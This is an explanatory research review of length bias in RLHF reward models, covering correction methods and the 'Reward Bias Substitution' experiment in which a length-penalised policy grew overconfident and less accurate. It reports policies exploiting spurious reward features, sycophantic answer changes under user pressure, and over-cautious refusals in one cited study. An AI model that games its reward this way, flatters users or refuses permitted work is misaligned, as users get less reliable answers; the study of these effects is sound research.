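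It was slightly more accurate than the standard reward model, though not with two other base models, and it remained more accurate than the other corrections. The idea still suits summaries, because the third head could learn to reward extra length more in a summary of an eventful 480-token post than in a summary of a 100-token post with one question.

#### Where the reward rises fastest

A correction also depends on how reward varies with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* trains a small neural network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. It then trains the reward model further on preferences, penalising any correlation between its scores and that prediction. Training alternates between the two models to keep the prediction up to date.

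The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token can't match this shape, because a penalty large enough to correct the scores of short responses is too large for long ones.

With a 7B Qwen model, the correction lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% when the preferred response was longer and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% when it was shorter. Overall accuracy hardly changed. A policy trained with DPO on the corrected model's preferences wrote responses averaging 757 characters, against 1,089 for one trained on the standard model's. Its uncorrected win rate was still higher, at 67.3% against 61.7%. This win rate is better evidence than a length-controlled one, because a judge biased towards length would have favoured the policy with longer responses.

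The paper treats the whole curve as bias, but useful information could produce the same shape. The first 100 tokens of a reply may answer the question, and the next 100 may mostly repeat or qualify the answer. The training data were conversations, so the curve for summaries may be different. If it is similar, summaries of 24 to 48 tokens are on the steep part, and a correction would subtract the most per token where another token is most likely to add a fact.

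### Wordiness when correctness is fixed

School mathematics allows a cleaner test, because an answer can become longer without becoming more correct. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct answer and an incorrect one, then rewrite the correct answer to be much wordier. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the wordy rewrites 477.

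The study then measured how often each of five reward models scored a correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model whose scores depended first on correctness should do so equally often with either version of the correct answer.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Wordy correct answer | Difference in points | Difference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
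| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −5.5 |

The older DeBERTa model was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, so its 83.7% accuracy with wordy answers came almost entirely from length. The four newer models, which include some of the best-performing open reward models, had the opposite bias and chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

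Fein and colleagues attribute the drop to overcorrection, since the newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. Flaws in the rewrites may explain part of it, because a longer explanation has more room for a wrong step. But the alternative had the wrong final answer, so a wordy solution with the right answer should still usually have scored higher.

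Their correction removes a direction for wordiness from each of the reward model's internal representations before the model computes a score. They find this direction by averaging the representations of wordy correct answers and of concise correct answers, then subtracting one average from the other. The correction reduced the difference for all five reward models, whichever way they were biased, and lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

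On that benchmark, the four newer models still tended to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations between reward and length of 0.27 to 0.47. Subtracting reward from long responses because of these correlations would probably strengthen the models' penalty on wordy correct answers. A positive correlation between length and score is therefore poor evidence that a reward model gives higher scores for padding. Removing the wordiness direction slightly raised the correlation for these models, as correcting an excessive penalty should.

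A similar test is possible for some errors in summaries. The summary "Landlord says my lease ends in June. Can he do that?" is wrong about the lease, so a reward model should give it a lower score than either the terse or the padded summary. If the model did this more often for one of the two than for the other, the difference would measure a bias for or against padding.

Coverage is harder to test in this way. A correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct after a wordy rewrite, but a summary usually gets longer because someone adds a fact, which changes its quality. There is also no answer key for whether a summary of the landlord post should include the extra £300 a month in rent, because that depends on the reader.

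## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter, as intended, but the model also got more trivia questions wrong while expressing slightly more confidence in its answers. The paper calls this "reward bias substitution", meaning that correcting one bias leads the model to exploit another. The experiment used a chat model rather than a summariser, but researchers have applied the same kind of penalty to Reddit summaries.

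### Twelve training runs

The researchers started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model from 2024, and trained it on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of requests to chat assistants. An 8B Skywork reward model scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each λ value (0, 4 and 8). Training lasted 600 steps, with a KL penalty of 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

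The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to the same prompt, four in this case, and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The table shows the subtraction for four answers with invented scores.

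| Tokens | Score | Relative reward, λ = 0 | Relative reward, λ = 4 | Relative reward, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | −3.0 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| 160 | 13 | 0.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| 200 | 14 | +1.0 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 240 | 15 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −2.8 |

Without a penalty, training favours the longest answer, but at λ = 8 it favours the shortest, even though the reward model scored that answer lowest.

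After training, the researchers tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer. For TriviaQA, the policy also output a probability that its answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers.

| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
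| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within ten bands of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

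Compared with no penalty, the larger penalty shortened answers by 17%. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4. Ordinary RLHF can't explain these changes, because the policies trained without a penalty stayed close to the starting model on both measures.

The length penalty made the model more overconfident, mainly by lowering its accuracy. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Of those 19 extra points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

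The size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Testing on 1,000 questions alone would give a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points, so most of that range must come from differences between the four training runs. At λ = 4, the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or close to the margin of error.

There was also little length bias to remove. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, and λ = 4 brought them back to about their original length. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a penalty that is too strong than about one that only cancels a bias.

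### Whether confidence replaced length

The researchers attribute the overconfidence to reward models that favour confident wording and give lower scores to correct answers that hedge. Hedges also add tokens. "Probably Canberra, though I'm not certain" is longer than "Canberra", so a length penalty also trains the policy to drop the hedge.

This could explain the rise in confidence, but not why the policy could no longer name the capital of Australia. Answers on the trivia test consist of a guess and a probability, which leaves hardly any text to cut, so shorter explanations probably didn't cause the loss of accuracy. A strong penalty may have damaged the policy in a way that doesn't show up on multiple-choice questions.

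The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence. They suggest regressing reward on stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, with length held constant. Another useful test would be to train a policy on the length penalty without the reward model. If its confidence rose just as much, the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher could not be the cause.

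They also didn't measure refusals, which would presumably count as wrong answers. They think an increase in refusals is unlikely, but a small discrepancy leaves that possibility open. By the usual formula, calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, yet at λ = 8 the error is 0.41 and the gap is 0.43. Some answers may have counted towards accuracy without having a usable confidence figure.

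A length penalty doesn't always push a model towards confidence. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty on three other models and found that win rates still declined late in training. They attributed the remaining problem to over-cautious refusals. They gave examples of these but didn't compare them with the unpenalised policy. If both accounts are right, the side effect of a length penalty depends on the model and the reward, and researchers would have to check for several possible side effects.

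### An example with two features

A short calculation, using the paper's formula and illustrative numbers, shows how a penalty on length could raise confidence. Length and confidence are measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Suppose their correlation in that model's answers is −0.5, because longer answers tend to hedge more. The reward gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence, and the KL coefficient β is 1.

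If the features are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, and c is the list of reward weights, the best policy under the KL penalty shifts the average features by

shift = Σc / β

This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting distribution by exp(reward/β). Doing this to a normal distribution moves its centre but keeps its spread. Here the two shifts are:

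length = (weight on length) − 0.5 × (weight on confidence)

confidence = (weight on confidence) − 0.5 × (weight on length)

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 1 |

The original reward has two effects on confidence that cancel out. Rewarding confidence raises it by 0.5, and rewarding length lowers it by 0.5 because longer answers hedge more. Removing length from the reward leaves only the first effect. The weight on confidence stays at 0.5, so anyone inspecting the corrected reward would find no new bias.

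The result depends on the sign of the correlation. Length is probably positively correlated with the number of paragraphs, for instance. If that correlation is +0.5, the same calculation gives a shift in length of 1.25 before the correction and 0.25 after it, and a shift in paragraphs of 1 before and 0.5 after. Removing the reward for length would then halve the policy's excess of paragraphs without a separate correction for them.

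The same reasoning applies to quality. If quality correlates with length at 0.3 in the starting model's answers, removing the 1-point reward for length lowers average quality by 0.3 standard deviations, because the policy's answers had been improving partly as a by-product of getting longer.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

The paper classifies corrections by what they do to the trained policy.

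| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of outputs can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Such scores include a reward model's accuracy on labelled pairs and the correlation between its rewards and output length. The result holds even for scores calculated with the true quality of every output in the set.

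The proof uses one reward model, one test set and four starting models. The reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, although only quality matters. The correction removes length. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but their correlations differ across the starting models, so training with β = 1 leads to different results.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
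|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the test set are the same in every row, so any score based only on them is also the same and can't be accurate for all four outcomes.

The paper's version of the proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where this table uses −0.5, so in the paper the second feature falls instead of rising. The paper's definition counts a change in either direction, so a length penalty that also reduced overconfidence could be labelled "contaminated". The proof still holds with the sign reversed, as in the table, and the second feature then rises, as the term "substitution" suggests.

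The theorem assumes that training reaches the best policy for the reward, that someone has decided which features are spurious, and that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed. It also assumes that the test set differs from the starting model's own outputs. If researchers instead sample the test set from the starting model and know β, they can estimate the results of training by giving more weight to high-reward outputs. This estimate is poor when the trained policy favours outputs that the starting model rarely produces.

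The proof also shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In practice, fixed tests are still somewhat informative. In experiments by Wen and colleagues (2025) that the paper cites, reward models' benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked for choosing the best of several outputs, and 0.61 with how well they worked for reinforcement learning. A researcher could reasonably use a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but not to certify that a length correction had no side effects.

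### Measuring the trained policy

The remedy is to train one policy with the correction and one without, then measure true quality and the other spurious features in their outputs. The correction has succeeded if true quality is higher with it and no other spurious feature has changed. The paper proves that these measurements are sufficient, but this is nearly true by definition because the paper uses the same measurements to define its categories.

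True quality is hard to measure. The researchers used TriviaQA accuracy to represent it, which makes sense for trivia but not for every request to a chat assistant. If they had used MMLU instead, the same policies would have shown no loss of quality.

The paper recommends a short reinforcement learning run, or choosing the best of several outputs by reward, with at least two starting models from different families. It also recommends tracking length, confidence and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user), and estimating quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's specification. Even then, researchers can claim only that nothing they measured had replaced length.

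They should also report how widely the reward scores vary before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings and accuracies unchanged, but it affects training in the same way as doubling the KL penalty. In the two-feature example, it would reduce the shift in length from 0.75 to 0.375. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore seem to reduce length bias when it has only weakened training.

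The researchers applied this standard to 30 published papers on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to establish success:

- Five had at least one setting in which true quality fell. For two of these, the evidence came from the researchers' own re-tests.
- Twelve reported that the trained policy had improved, but didn't report the other features needed to rule out substitution.
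- The remaining 13 didn't measure a change in the trained policy's quality.

Where a paper gave margins of error, the researchers counted a change only if it exceeded them. Otherwise, they considered only the direction of the change. None of the 30 papers had measured confidence in the trained policy's outputs.

This shows that evidence is missing, not that the corrections failed. The researchers defined the standard themselves, and most of the papers came out before it existed. They also applied it to the wordiness correction of Fein and colleagues, which was earlier work by three members of their own team. In their re-tests, that correction improved results for four of five reward models, but for the fifth its win rate against the uncorrected model was only 46.2%.

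### Other features that reward models favour

Substitution needs another feature that the reward model favours and that varies with length. The researchers looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts.

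One plausible reason is that telling people they behaved badly takes more explanation than agreeing with them. If so, a length penalty might encourage agreement, but the training experiment didn't show this. When a user questioned a correct answer, policies trained without a penalty changed it to a wrong one 58% of the time, compared with 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8. These differences were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the starting model's rate of 65% left little room for an increase, but 65% is well short of 100%. Abandoning a correct fact under pressure may also be a different habit from siding with someone in a quarrel.

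Reward models can also favour features unrelated to length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited the Skywork reward model from the training experiment by rewriting responses without changing their length. It favoured 10 of 17 features that a strong language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A length filter can't remove such preferences, because the better and worse versions are equally long.

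### Correcting several features at once

One way to try to avoid increasing one feature while correcting another is to correct several together. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) targeted five: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of a response's words that also appear in the request. They looked for neurons in the reward model whose activity rose or fell with each feature across 500 examples. When the model scored a new response, they set each of these neurons to its median activity, so that it no longer varied with the response. They changed fewer than 2% of the model's neurons.

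In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training data instead. They estimated how giving more weight to each preference pair would affect a reward model's errors on the RM-Bench benchmark, calculated weights that should make the model rely less on style, and retrained it with them. This method keeps all the original pairs, whereas a length filter gives some examples a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

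RM-Bench pairs correct responses with incorrect ones, written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. In the Easy pairs, the correct response is more elaborate. In the Normal pairs the styles match, and in the Hard pairs the incorrect response is more elaborate. A reward model that scored responses only on their content should do about equally well on all three kinds of pair. Both teams used this benchmark, with different reward models.

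| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Calibration by length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX | Neurons for five features | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting with 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
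| Gemma 2 9B | Reweighting with 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

Accuracy on the Normal pairs changed by less than 2 points in every case. The corrections therefore did little to improve judgements of content, and mainly changed how much style could override them. Calibration overcorrected FsfairX, which was then more accurate on pairs where the incorrect response was the more elaborate one than on pairs where the correct response was.

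Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the usual trade-off between Easy and Hard pairs, but it hardly changed the FsfairX reward model. On another benchmark, accuracy on pairs whose better response was shorter rose from 77.9% to 78.0%, while a simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%.

On that benchmark the length penalty also reduced other biases. On pairs where the better response had fewer paragraphs, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 86.6%. On pairs where it had fewer exclamation marks, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.3%. Both gains are expected from the two-feature example if these features increase with length. But the results come from fixed pairs, so they don't show how a trained policy would behave.

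The team also trained policies with DPO on preferences from the corrected reward models. With FsfairX and Llama-3-8B, the neuron method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 49.7% to 51.2% and left response length almost unchanged. The length penalty shortened responses by about a fifth and lowered the win rate to 46.9%, though the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.8% to 44.0%. With another reward model and Gemma 2 9B, however, the neuron method's win rate fell from 57.2% to 56.6%.

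Wang and colleagues found that their own reweighting method, when used with three targets, one for each level of difficulty, sharply reduced accuracy on safety-related requests that a model should answer rather than refuse. They traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by treating those pairs separately in an experiment. They then used 15 targets, one for each combination of the three difficulty levels and five kinds of request. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3. The side effect was visible on a fixed benchmark because that benchmark happened to have a category for such requests, but it might not have one for overconfidence or invented details.

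### What a length penalty might do to summaries

*Reward Bias Substitution* doesn't test summarisation, but its theory also applies to R-DPO, the length-penalised version of DPO that researchers have tried on TL;DR. The length and win rate of the resulting summaries can't show whether they also changed in other ways, such as stating more things as fact.

Such a change is easy to imagine. For the landlord post, a policy under pressure to save words might write:

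> Landlord is selling, so I have to leave in June.

This is two words shorter than the terse summary, but it treats the disputed question of whether the tenant has to leave as settled. A reward model biased toward confident wording might score it highly.

However, the summaries seem more likely to lose coverage. A trivia answer can be complete in one word, but a summary needs words for each fact, so coverage should correlate positively with length. Removing the reward for length would then lower coverage, according to the paper's formula. If no spurious feature changed, this would be overcorrection rather than substitution in the paper's terms. Copying might not change, since it was almost unrelated to length in the comparisons by Stiennon and colleagues.

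The assumption that each feature can vary on its own is also doubtful for very short summaries, because a ten-word summary can't cover all seven facts about the landlord.

A fixed limit on length could have a similar side effect. In the two-feature example, if every answer must have exactly the starting model's average length, the reward for confidence raises confidence by 0.375, compared with no change under the original reward. If the required length is instead 0.75 units above that average, which the policy would have chosen anyway, confidence doesn't change. In this simple model, a limit has this effect only if it makes outputs shorter than they would otherwise be. The 48-token limit on Reddit summaries probably did that, since the policies wrote close to it.

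Researchers could test for these effects by training two TL;DR policies that differ only in the length penalty. They would compare the summaries for coverage, copying, unsupported claims and disputed points stated as settled. Checking accuracy should be easier than for most chat answers, because a summary should claim only what its post supports.
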